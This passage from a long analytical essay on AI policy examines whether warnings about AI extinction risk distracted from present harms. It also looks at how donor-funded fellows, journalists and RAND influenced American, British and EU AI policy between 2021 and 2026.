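The first work cited in the pause letter was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) objected within days in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, including watermarks, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They blamed longtermism for directing concern towards imaginary digital minds while companies exploited workers, took people's data, filled the world with synthetic media and concentrated power in a few hands. They also argued that describing AI systems as powerful minds shifts responsibility from the builders to the systems.

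They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs and to take responsibility for what their products generate. They also wanted people already affected by AI to have a say, such as artists whose work companies had taken and workers traumatised by filtering model output.

Gebru and colleagues wrote that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms. That is an overstatement, since the letter raised propaganda and asked for liability, but it did ignore the workers and the data. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, told Reuters that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, a complaint close to Altman's own. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (2023), she called ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have".

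After the May statement, other critics questioned whether the signatories meant it. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argued that if the executives who signed believed current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to national governments. A signatory could answer that the danger lay in later systems, or that stopping alone would leave the field to less careful rivals, though the second answer is convenient for anybody who wants to keep building.

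In June 2023 *Nature* published an editorial siding with the critics, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. As Swoboda and colleagues summarise it, the editors made two complaints. They thought the doomsday story encouraged nations to race for AI, which brings companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. The editors also thought it let a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion and shut out everyone else.

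Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher and former academic director of the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, replied twice to the charge of distraction. In *Nature and the Machines*, Price and Connelly (2023) thought it absurd to assume that people cannot worry about two things at once. They added that present harms and extinction risks are connected. If addictive algorithms worsen a mental health crisis, for example, society will be less able to handle any other threat.

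Price (2024) then used risk management to argue, in *Big bang, low bar*, that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals. NASA's engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100. With seven people on board, that is an expected loss of 0.07 lives per launch. A disaster that killed all eight billion people would have the same expected loss at a probability of about 1 in 114 billion.

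Almost any story about the end of the world could meet such a low standard, an objection that philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Price replies that experts' estimates of AI risk are far from tiny, and he suggests a more practical standard from commercial aviation, which has roughly one serious accident per ten million flights. His argument therefore depends on those estimates, and the researchers who make them often influence one another. But it could hold even if the estimates were much too high. A survey of machine learning researchers found a median estimate of 5% for outcomes such as extinction. If the true figure were a thousand times smaller, it would still be 500 times the aviation rate.

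Price makes a good case that the editors were wrong to dismiss the risk as fearmongering. His case against their claim that talking about it helps the companies is weaker, because a company can profit from discussing a real danger. Even if the risk deserves serious study, that does not settle how much of a minister's time it should take.

### The distraction argument, step by step

The critics rarely set out their reasoning in full. It seems to need four premises:

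1. People and institutions have limited attention, time and money to spend on AI.
2. Talk of extinction uses up a substantial share of them.
3. That share would otherwise have gone to AI's present harms.
4. Present harms deserve it more.

If all four are true, talk of extinction sets back work on present harms, and people should do less of it.

Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), an essay by four AI researchers, is one of the few pieces to explain how extinction warnings could distract from present harms. It argues that people take cues from one another about what to attend to, so a whole society can fixate on one subject. Attention is limited, but the total amount people give to AI can grow, as it did enormously after ChatGPT. An article about extinction may have displaced one about football or inflation rather than one about AI's present harms. An alarming story might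 even lead readers to ask what else is wrong with the technology.

Swoboda and colleagues examined an institutional version of the distraction argument. It holds that talk of extinction attracts investment, lets executives dominate policy debates while arguing for self-regulation, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that does not yet exist. They found little support for any of these links. Investment in generative AI did rise nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation. Executives were already prominent because they were rich and powerful, and tobacco and energy executives gained influence while playing down risks.

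One of the paper's authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. Some of the paper's evidence is also thin. To show that companies care about present harms, it cites Google's withdrawal of an image generator that had produced historically inaccurate pictures, but an embarrassing product failure reveals little about how Google lobbies legislators. The paper does accept that there are some trade-offs. For instance, cleaning biased material out of training data may do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

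### What extinction headlines do to public opinion

One version of the charge is psychological. *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024), a post on BMJ's medical ethics blog, asked, "Why worry about algorithmic bias when we face a robot apocalypse?" If extinction makes everything else look trivial, people who have just read about it would be expected to care less about bias.

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this prediction in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in all, and registered their hypotheses in advance so that they could not choose them to fit the results. The first experiment had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

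Participants in the treatment groups each read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read only about AI as an existential threat, another about its immediate harms to society, and a third about its benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing style would be the same across groups.

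Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The table shows the average change in these ratings among people who read the extinction headlines, compared with the control group. The p-value in brackets is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the testing of many hypotheses. Researchers conventionally look for a value below 0.05.

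| What participants rated | Scale | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 (<0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 (<0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
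| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The extinction headlines made people somewhat more worried about extinction. Distraction would have lowered their ratings of immediate harms, but six of the seven estimates rose, though mostly by amounts that could be due to chance. The exception was in the second experiment, where readers rated the impact of immediate harms lower by 0.42 points out of ten. This narrowly missed statistical significance and is the best evidence for distraction in the study. The third experiment measured the same thing with more people and found no such effect. Every group in that experiment thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely.

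The study is good evidence against the psychological version of the charge. Still, each participant read only a few headlines once, and by 2024 even the control group had lived through a year of news about extinction. Participants also rated each risk separately, so they could give them all high ratings, whereas the critics are worried about what happens when people have to choose. More importantly, the experiments measured the attitudes of ordinary people, while most critics were complaining about legislators and regulators. Parliamentary committees have limited time for hearings and regulators have limited staff, and no survey of the public can show how they divide those resources.

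### Whether the warnings move the public at all

Another study, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), did make people choose between messages about AI. In October 2025, it tested 18 messages, three for each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. The researchers wanted to know which messages would make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

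Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children, and those about existential risk came last overall. Existential risk ranked worst or second worst in most demographic groups, and came fourth out of six even among people aged 18 to 24, the group most receptive to it. Internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low despite the two open letters, and searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported on a teenager who had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot.

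Several of the authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to demand stricter rules on AI, and they believe the extinction risk is real, so their finding was unwelcome to their own side. The study tested only wording, however, and three messages cannot represent everything one could say about extinction. The authors also noticed that a single badly received message had lowered the score for mental health. Participants chose between sentences on a screen, which takes much less effort than attending a protest.

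A minority does respond to such warnings. In September 2025, the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The call has drawn 134,015 signatures, about four times as many as the pause letter.

If talk of extinction hardly moved most people up to 2025, it cannot have taken much of their attention away from anything else. It could still have distracted policymakers. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that insiders tend to decide policy when the public does not care much about an issue, and the May statement reached von der Leyen's speech without a mass movement behind it. If distraction happened, it is more likely to show up in laws and budgets than in public opinion.

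### Laws, grants and searches

Swoboda and colleagues take much of their evidence on whether extinction warnings distract from present harms from a check that Grunewald made in late 2023. Grunewald worked in AI governance and was closer to the safety side than the ethics side, but noticed that both sides had been arguing about distraction without looking at any data.

President Joe Biden issued the main American AI policy of the period, an executive order, at the end of October 2023, five months after the extinction statement. It covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, had warned that month that talk of extinction would divert resources and legislative attention, but she called the order "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and privacy. The best evidence for the charge that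 extinction warnings distract from present harms came from the UK's AI summit in November 2023, where three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects close to extinction.

Funding for groups that work on present harms also grew. In 2021 the Ford Foundation awarded the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it awarded the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Ford's support for DAIR, Gebru's institute, rose from about $330,000 a year to $550,000. On 1 November ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms.

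Grunewald also compared Google searches before and after the spring of 2023. Interest in algorithmic bias, AI ethics and most of the field's leading figures held steady or rose. Grunewald used a simple statistical model to try to separate interest in extinction from interest in AI generally, and found effects close to zero for most topics. The clearest negative effect was on copyright, where a rise of one standard deviation in searches about extinction went with a fall of 0.3. The same rise went with an increase of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League. Grunewald considered the model weak evidence because other causes could easily have affected both kinds of search.

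All of this counts against the claim that present harms lost ground in absolute terms. But everything to do with AI was growing in 2023, and the critics can reply that present harms would have gained even more ground if nobody had been talking about extinction. The check also covered only a few months, and foundations often take longer to change their priorities.

*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) puts Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety at $336 million. Ford's grants are tiny by comparison. But that money did not necessarily come at the expense of AI ethics. Open Philanthropy also funded causes such as global health and farm animals, and if its donors had never heard of AI risk, they would probably have given more to work such as malaria prevention.

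In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models, arguing that it overlooked smaller systems that might do as much damage. One would expect the opposite result if talk of extinction had taken over the legislative agenda.

Some people have worked on both present harms and extinction risk. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth group, jointly called for American laws to address present harms and emerging threats. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argued that fixing AI's current problems could also help prevent extinction. That is plausible for liability and outside audits, which would make a company more careful about any kind of harm.

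### Which harms deserve the attention

Loi and colleagues wrote for AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that campaigns on the social effects of automated systems. They take long-term risks seriously and accept that work on those risks and work on present harms could in theory inform each other. They argue that longtermist calculations make this impossible in practice, because a violation of someone's rights today is treated as a small number to be weighed against an enormous one. They conclude that "one framework is designed to override the other".

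Loi and colleagues also argue that human rights violations can erode democracy, and that a society with broken institutions may be unable to cope with any serious threat. Longtermists could accept this argument without giving up their own premises. Loi and colleagues think longtermists neglect this risk because it is harder to model than an AI that escapes control, but they admit that nobody has yet done the research to establish whether this bias exists.

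Their criticism is strong against a funder who ranks causes by multiplying small probabilities by trillions of future lives, but weaker against someone who fears for people now alive. Grunewald, like Bristow and colleagues, concluded that the two sides' real disagreement was about how large the risks are.

### The tobacco comparison and the AI Act

In April 2026, Kayser-Bril, AlgorithmWatch's head of journalism, extended his contrast between AI and tobacco executives to the nuclear industry, which has always played down its real risk of catastrophic accidents. He also believes that Musk had already diverted attention to the future in 2013, when he promoted the hyperloop, an imaginary transport system, to derail plans for high-speed rail in California.

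Kayser-Bril blames talk of extinction for the weakening of the AI Act. In early 2023, he writes, politicians were discussing discrimination and deepfakes, but the pause letter shifted their attention to the future. In September, von der Leyen repeated the extinction statement and, seconds later, praised voluntary rules. A few months later, she "pushed for watering down much of the AI Act".

This account is partly right. Kayser-Bril found no mention of societal collapse in the risks that the Commission attributed to AI in 2021, and two years later its president, Ursula von der Leyen, quoted a warning about extinction. But after quoting it, and before praising voluntary rules, she urged the Parliament to pass the AI Act quickly. The voluntary commitments she wanted in Europe were to follow the Act's principles until it came into force.

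The dates do not fit either. The Commission proposed the law in 2021, and during negotiations governments and the Parliament made it stricter in one important respect by adding a chapter on general-purpose models, the kind that power ChatGPT (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025). The EU published the finished law in July 2024, ten months after the speech. The Commission did not propose to loosen it until November 2025, and the changes received final approval in June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

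Those changes did weaken protection against present harms for a time, by postponing the rules for high-risk systems, which include software for hiring and credit decisions. *AB, yüksek riskli yapay zeka kurallarını erteledi* (Şeker, 2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those built into other products. But the same package banned AI tools that create sexual images of people without their consent and gave companies less time to start labelling AI-generated content, which suggests that legislators had not forgotten present harms.

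Officials defended the delay on grounds of competitiveness. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who thinks the Act regulates too much, writes that the delay was presented as "simplification", "burden reduction" and protection for European business. She dismisses the changes as more cosmetic than real. Companies lobbied over the Act throughout, and the official reasons may not be the true ones, but fear of extinction would be an odd reason to postpone rules on AI.

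A different passage in von der Leyen's 2023 speech is a more likely origin for the delay. Shortly before she turned to AI, she promised to cut companies' reporting obligations by a quarter and asked Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, to write a report on competitiveness. DIGITALEUROPE, the technology industry's European association, responded the same day with *Our reaction to Ursula von der Leyen's State of the European Union* (2023), which praised her plans for competitiveness and complained about her "pessimistic portrayal of AI".

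## 2022–2025: Privately funded advisers in Washington and London

### How a donation becomes a desk in Congress

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit founded in 2022, places people with technical training in American policy jobs. According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I* (2023), the institute argues that technology changes faster than lawmakers can learn about it, so government needs staff who already understand it.

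Open Philanthropy supplied Horizon's first $2.9 million, according to the Washington Examiner's November 2025 investigation, *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, added $11.8 million in 2023. Horizon trains its fellows, helps them find hosts, and pays them for the year or two they work there. Hosts can be senators' offices, congressional committees, federal departments or think tanks. They direct the fellows' work and get full-time specialists without paying their salaries. Grantable's *Horizon Fellowship* lists the pay as $113,000 a year, or $75,000 for junior fellows, plus up to $21,000 for health care, training and moving.

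The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows universities and non-profits to lend employees to federal agencies while continuing to pay them. Agencies do not have to report these loans to the government's personnel office. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected to that secrecy in 2024 when he opened an inquiry into AI staff paid by outside organizations. His office announced the inquiry in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*.

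Donors do not always pay for staff loaned to the government under the Act. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes how Jason Matheny, while working in the White House, brought in Ben Buchanan from CSET, the Georgetown centre Matheny had founded with Open Philanthropy's money. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan, and the government reimbursed it monthly. Buchanan said that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff, and that President Trump had hired AI experts in the same way. The newspaper cautioned that a tie to a donor does not prove that the donor gave orders, because donors often back people who already agree with them.

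The fellowships also start careers. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a sympathetic evaluation for donors, found that Horizon had placed every fellow and that everyone who had finished was still working in policy or public service. It also said it was too early to judge this record. If the pattern lasts, a donor who funds a fellow for two years may help start a twenty-year career in government.

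Horizon's funding has become harder to trace. In 2024 it received about $10.9 million through National Philanthropic Trust and Vanguard Charitable, two large managers of charitable accounts, according to the tax filings in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Both make grants on the advice of account holders, whom the filings do not identify.

### Politico's first investigation

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying, through Horizon, for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised the findings for Fortune. The three senators working most closely with Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, on his inquiry into AI regulation were Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or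 a related subject. So did Richard Blumenthal, who was promoting a plan to license AI developers. His fellow had come directly from OpenAI. Other fellows worked in the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, and for two congressional committees helping to write AI rules.

Critics quoted by Politico feared that the fellows would steer Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would restrict companies immediately. They also saw a conflict of interest. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected that the AI industry was placing its own staff in Congress, where they might write the laws that govern the industry.

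Stretton's description fits the fellow from OpenAI better than the others. Open Philanthropy was a charity, not an AI company, but its main donor, Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for the fellowships, had invested in Anthropic in 2021. He could still have profited from a law that helped Anthropic while Politico was reporting. In 2025 he moved the stake, by then worth roughly $500 million, into his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict.

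Lazzaro's description of the influence as covert is too strong for 2023, because Horizon published a list of its fellows and Open Philanthropy published its grants. But neither list showed what a fellow in a senator's office was working on.

Open Philanthropy's spokesman replied that Horizon was a separate organisation, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. Horizon told the Washington Examiner that it takes no policy positions, that its fellows and donors "span the ideological spectrum", and that the host alone directs a fellow's work. It also denies screening applicants for their beliefs. The Examiner counted nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and reported that some fellows had published essays arguing against predictions of an AI apocalypse or against heavy regulation.

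These replies answer the claim that Horizon sends out agents with instructions, but they are weaker against the concern that donors influence Congress by choosing which kinds of expertise to fund. A donor who wants Congress to take AI risk seriously does not have to tell any fellow what to think, because paying for specialists in AI and biotechnology, rather than in housing or tax, already affects which subjects an office can handle well.

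Critics on the left thought these advisers had made Washington more aggressive. Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) argued that think tanks close to the movement had used their access to President Biden's White House to present AI as a new arms race. Open Philanthropy had funded CSET partly because it thought security officials cared too much about technological superiority. If Jacobin is right, Open Philanthropy's funding had nearly the opposite of its intended effect.

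### What the money compares with

Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, by Lazzaro's figures. A Horizon fellow costs at most about $134,000 a year in pay and benefits. If each of the 15 congressional placements lasted one year, they cost at most about $2 million in total, or 3% of what the five companies spent in 2022.

The $69 million overstates the companies' lobbying on AI because it also covers tax, privacy and competition. But comparing spending understates the fellows' access, since a fellow is in the office when the senator's staff decide what to put in a bill, while a lobbyist has to ask for a meeting. Companies must also disclose what they spend on lobbying, and no similar rule requires agencies to disclose their borrowed staff.

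Critics can also cite a much larger figure from the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who estimated that a small group of donors had put more than $1 billion into work on existential risk from AI, with Open Philanthropy by far the largest donor (Fortune, 2025). Her total covers many years and a great deal of research, so it should be compared with the companies' combined spending on research, publicity and lobbying. In response, Open Philanthropy denied that it was against technology, telling Fortune that scientific progress had "drastically improved human well-being" and that much of its work promoted such progress.

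Privately funded fellowships existed before Horizon. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in congressional offices since 1973, and a newer group, TechCongress, does the same for technologists. Horizon has given money to both, according to Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. At least one other technology donor also helped staff the White House before effective altruists did. Winters (2022), in *Playing Both Sides*, described how Schmidt Futures, the philanthropy of the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, indirectly paid the salaries of people in Biden's science office while Schmidt was heavily invested in AI companies.

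So the practice is ordinary, and any objection to Horizon on principle applies to these programmes too. Horizon's early funding was unusual in that most of it came from one couple, whose foundation also paid for research and advocacy on policies the fellows might handle.

### Paid reporters

The Washington Examiner then reported, in *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, that the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism was paying the salaries of reporters at Bloomberg, *Time*, the *Guardian*, NBC News and other outlets. Tarbell had 7 fellows in 2024 and 16 in 2025. Open Philanthropy was its largest donor, and the Future of Life Institute gave it between $100,000 and $1 million.

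The newspaper read the 2025 fellows' published work and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent subjects. It did not compare them with other reporters on the same beat, who also write a great deal about safety and regulation, so it could not show that the money had changed the coverage. The stories it listed were about chatbots and self-harm, deepfakes, bigoted output, cheating and the energy that data centres use, which does not suggest a focus on extinction. AI ethics researchers have asked for more attention to several of these subjects.

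Tarbell said that neither it nor its donors have any control over what fellows write, and that it chooses fellows for journalistic skill. When a fellow at NBC reported accusations that OpenAI was using legal tactics against its critics, including the Future of Life Institute, NBC properly told its readers that the institute helped to fund the fellow's salary. Disclosure does not remove the donors' power to decide which subject gets an extra reporter when newsrooms are cutting staff. NBC announced large layoffs a month after its fellow arrived.

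### RAND and Biden's executive order

The most serious claim of influence concerns the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that has advised the American government since the 1940s. Matheny became its president in 2022. In April 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million to spend at Matheny's discretion, and he used it for a policy training programme and a research fund, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*. Open Philanthropy gave another $10.5 million on the same terms that October, according to its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*. Tax filings in Grantable's *The Rand Corporation* list a separate $10 million from Good Ventures that year, and $39.3 million in all over 2023 and 2024.

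On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI. In mid-December Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that RAND had played a key part in writing it. According to Cruz's summary of the article, in a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, in particular for section 4, on safety and security. Liberty Nation, a partisan site, reported that an AI researcher had told Politico that RAND had gone beyond technical help and become an "influence operation", because it had proposed key provisions instead of helping the administration write up its own priorities.

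Cruz went further, writing that the order "captures all six" recommendations that a senior RAND official had made to Congress weeks earlier. The official was Jeff Alstott, a scientist who had worked in the White House, and he gave the recommendations on 19 September 2023. Readers can check the claim by comparing the recommendations in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023) with the published order (Federal Register, 2023).

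| What Alstott proposed | What the order did |
|---|---|
| Owners of computing clusters with more than 10,000 advanced chips must report them, secure them and check who uses them for very large computations | Owners must report very large clusters. The Commerce Department must propose rules making cloud companies identify foreign customers and report their large training runs |
| Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations must protect them from theft | Developers above the same threshold must report what protection they have |
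| Independent assessors examine these models, and unsafe ones can be held back | Developers must report the results of their own safety tests |
| A legal safe harbour lets companies and agencies share safety problems | No safe harbour. A new board advises on AI in critical infrastructure |
| Sellers of synthetic DNA and of the machines that make it must know their customers | A framework encourages sellers to screen customers, and federally funded researchers must buy from those that comply |
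| Sellers must screen any order longer than a set length, such as 50 base pairs, for dangerous sequences | The same framework sets standards for screening sequences |

Cruz overstated the match. Five of the six proposals have counterparts in the order, but nearly all of these are weaker. Alstott wanted the government to be able to stop the release of a dangerous model, but the order only required the developer to submit information. The order's threshold for reporting a cluster was also higher than the one he proposed, equivalent to tens of thousands of the best chips then on sale.

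The closest match is the figure of 10^26 operations, which measures how much arithmetic a computer does while training a model. Alstott described this as several times more than anyone had used before, so the threshold probably covered no existing general-purpose model when Biden signed the order. The same unusual number appeared in a RAND proposal and, six weeks later, in federal policy. That fits Politico's account well, but the number could also have been circulating among officials already, and Alstott, a former colleague of theirs, could have known it.

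Matheny told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed" an executive action expected the following week, according to the Washington Examiner. RAND later told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, and that its researchers had supplied expertise when officials asked for it. Both statements could be true if Matheny was describing his staff's work.

RAND's role in the order is therefore well supported by its own statements and by reporting. Claims about how large that role was rely on Politico's sources. The claim that Open Philanthropy's money led to any clause is an inference, and several facts weaken it. RAND already ran four research centres for the federal government and did not need a donor to get the government's attention. Matheny and Alstott had both worked in the White House. Open Philanthropy let Matheny decide how to spend its money,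 and its October gift came after Alstott had testified.

A donor that picks a leader whose views it knows has little need to attach conditions, which supports the inference. Luke Muehlhauser, the official who recommended both gifts, had also published his own policy list, *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy*, in which he stressed that the ideas were his and not Open Philanthropy's. The first idea, as reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Ideas for regulating AI safety* (2023), was to control exports of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The order also set a computing-power threshold, but used it to require reports and did not restrict exports.

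RAND's spokesman Jeffrey Hiday defended its work as the normal business of a think tank, which is to study important subjects and share the results with policymakers, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023). To guard against conflicts of interest, RAND trains staff, screens projects, requires staff to disclose their interests, and identifies who paid for the research it publishes. A footnote to Alstott's testimony sets out these rules and adds that testimony is not a research publication. Nothing suggests that RAND broke its rules, but the testimony does not mention Open Philanthropy, so the senators who heard it would have had to look up the grants themselves.

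In a letter, Cruz asked RAND to explain its role and to name everyone who had worked on the order. He wrongly called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning Anthropic and OpenAI. He also tied the order to what he described as a campaign to censor conservatives, though effective altruists had no particular programme on that subject. He separately urged the Justice Department to investigate whether foreign groups, including the Centre for the Governance of AI in Britain, had lobbied on American AI policy without registering as foreign agents.

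### The standards agency and the repeal

Biden's order gave much of the technical work to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was setting up an AI Safety Institute that could pay outside groups for research. On 14 December 2023 six members of the House Science Committee, three from each party, wrote to NIST's director to complain that AI safety findings "are often self-referential" and lack criticism from outside experts. They feared that NIST might fund tests that don't measure what they are meant to, or research that companies keep secret, and asked how it would award grants. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023) quotes the letter at length.

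The quoted passages do not name RAND, but news reports made the connection, including DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body* (2023). The members objected to the quality of a whole field, for much the same reasons as Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues, and in the same letter they praised NIST's work on trustworthy AI. Members of both parties signed the letter, so it is better evidence of real concern about standards than Cruz's letters, which he wrote as a Republican in an election year.

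President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The order had given the Commerce Department 90 days to impose the reporting duties, so they had lasted only about a year. Open Philanthropy gave RAND another $2.5 million that May, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*, so its funding evidently had aims beyond that order.

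### London

In Britain the disputed influence came mostly through briefings and appointments, and taxpayers funded the body that resulted. In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's government published a white paper that promised a "pro-innovation" approach and no new AI regulator. The extinction statement followed, and policymakers were "in a state of panic", according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023). By June Sunak was planning a world summit on AI safety. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind briefed him that year on whether AI threatened humanity's existence.

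The government put £100 million into what became the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team that would test advanced models. Its chair was Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had warned in the *Financial Times* that April against a race to "God-like AI". The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of the most advanced AI. Sunak then turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute.

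More than a hundred trade unions, rights groups and individuals called the summit a missed opportunity because it had left out the workers and communities whom AI affects most. Vice-President Kamala Harris argued during her visit that threats to individuals and communities matter as well as threats to humanity as a whole, and that misinformation is among the gravest dangers to democracy. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, later wrote in *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* that existential concerns had often "eclipsed" the material harms of corporate AI in policy fights, citing a Politico investigation by Laurie Clarke into the people advising Sunak. Spiked's *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI* (2023) declared that "the weirdos have captured Westminster" and blamed the fear of AI on a cluster of fringe ideologies, including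 effective altruism, and the billionaires who funded them.

Whatever influence the privately funded advisers had in London, they gained rather little by it. Sunak's government left office in July 2024 without passing any law to restrict advanced AI. The movement's ideas clearly influenced the summit's agenda and the choice of people, but the lasting result was a testing institute, which a government with no view on whether AI could cause human extinction might also want.

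Hassabis, the head of an AI laboratory, was the most direct adviser on record. In November 2024 he addressed the cabinet of Sunak's successor, Keir Starmer, which was struggling with budget cuts, and this time he presented AI as a solution. The government agreed at that meeting to commit itself to AI, according to New Statesman (2026). Critics of effective altruist advisers seldom mention that a company executive had such access to two successive prime ministers, and his advice to Starmer's cabinet also suited his company's business.

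### How to tell whether an adviser changed a decision

Most of the evidence against these programmes shows that a donor paid an adviser who then worked with officials who made a decision the donor liked. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, hosted a Horizon fellow, and in August 2025 he introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. Banks's office did not answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped write it. The fellow may have given Banks the idea, but a senator already worried about China would also be more likely to ask for a technology specialist.

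Horizon could help distinguish between these explanations because it knows which offices wanted a fellow. A researcher could compare the bills, letters and votes of offices that got one with those of similar offices that asked but did not, before and after the fellows arrived. If both groups changed in the same way, the fellows made little difference to policy. Critics would have much better evidence than they have now if only the offices with fellows moved towards the donors' positions. Interviews with members of Congress would add less, since few politicians will say that a junior aide changed their mind.

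In June 2026 Trump signed an order that invites developers to let the government examine new frontier models for 30 days before wider release. Participation is voluntary, and the order deals mainly with cyberattacks. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says some of its tasks resemble those in the order he had revoked. An administration hostile to effective altruism thus adopted government testing of advanced models, which suggests that Biden's officials might have done so without RAND. The comparison is imperfect, because models were far more capable by 2026 and the earlier order had made the idea familiar.

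The best evidence of RAND's influence on Biden's order would be the White House's dated drafts. If officials had written the threshold of 10^26 operations into a draft before RAND sent them anything, RAND supported a decision they had already made. If the threshold first appears in RAND's text, RAND changed at least that clause, but this would not show whether its researchers would have proposed it without Open Philanthropy's money.

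## 2023–2025: Did AI companies use fear to shape regulation in their favour?

### How a warning could keep rivals out

In 2023, both donor-funded advisers and the heads of large AI companies called for AI regulation in Washington. Many critics thought the companies were seeking an advantage over their rivals. On this account, a leading company warns that AI may cause a catastrophe, then proposes that nobody should build a powerful system without a government licence or a long series of safety tests. The critics argued that the company can meet these demands because it already employs lawyers and safety researchers, but many of its rivals cannot.

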